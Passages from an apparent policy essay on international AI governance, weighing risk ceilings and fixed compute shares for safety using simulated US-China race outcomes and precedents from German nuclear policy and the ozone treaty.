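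A risk trigger limits the estimated chance of disaster. Aviation regulators use such numerical limits, but they base their estimates on decades of flights and engine failures. The German nuclear exit shows what can happen without agreed limits. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants could withstand flooding and power cuts better than Fukushima had. The government closed them anyway, partly on the advice of a separate ethics commission. It may have been right to consider more than engineering, but no company could have predicted the result from the technical evidence.

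In Gan's simulations, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75 to 65 per cent if the follower is ignored. If the follower keeps racing, the same ceiling raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most when models are strongest, so an unrestrained rival catches up at that point and adds its own risks. A fixed rule that gives 5 per cent of compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety lowers the worldwide chance to 41 per cent. These results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it continues, the chance is 99 per cent with the ceiling and 86 per cent with the fixed shares. A risk ceiling therefore looks much better inside an agreement with China than as a rule the United States adopts alone.

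The precedents favour making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The ozone parties could speed up their cuts without waiting for ratification, while Germany's quick extension of reactor lives in 2010 lasted less than five months and ended in a decade of lawsuits. An AI agreement could set review dates by calendar and tighten the limit automatically when models pass a capability threshold. Raising the limit would require both governments to approve it after a panel had reported on the risk. But if the panel were too cautious, or one government blocked every increase to protect its own position, the other would eventually leave. Either government should therefore be able to demand a decision within a fixed time, such as three months.
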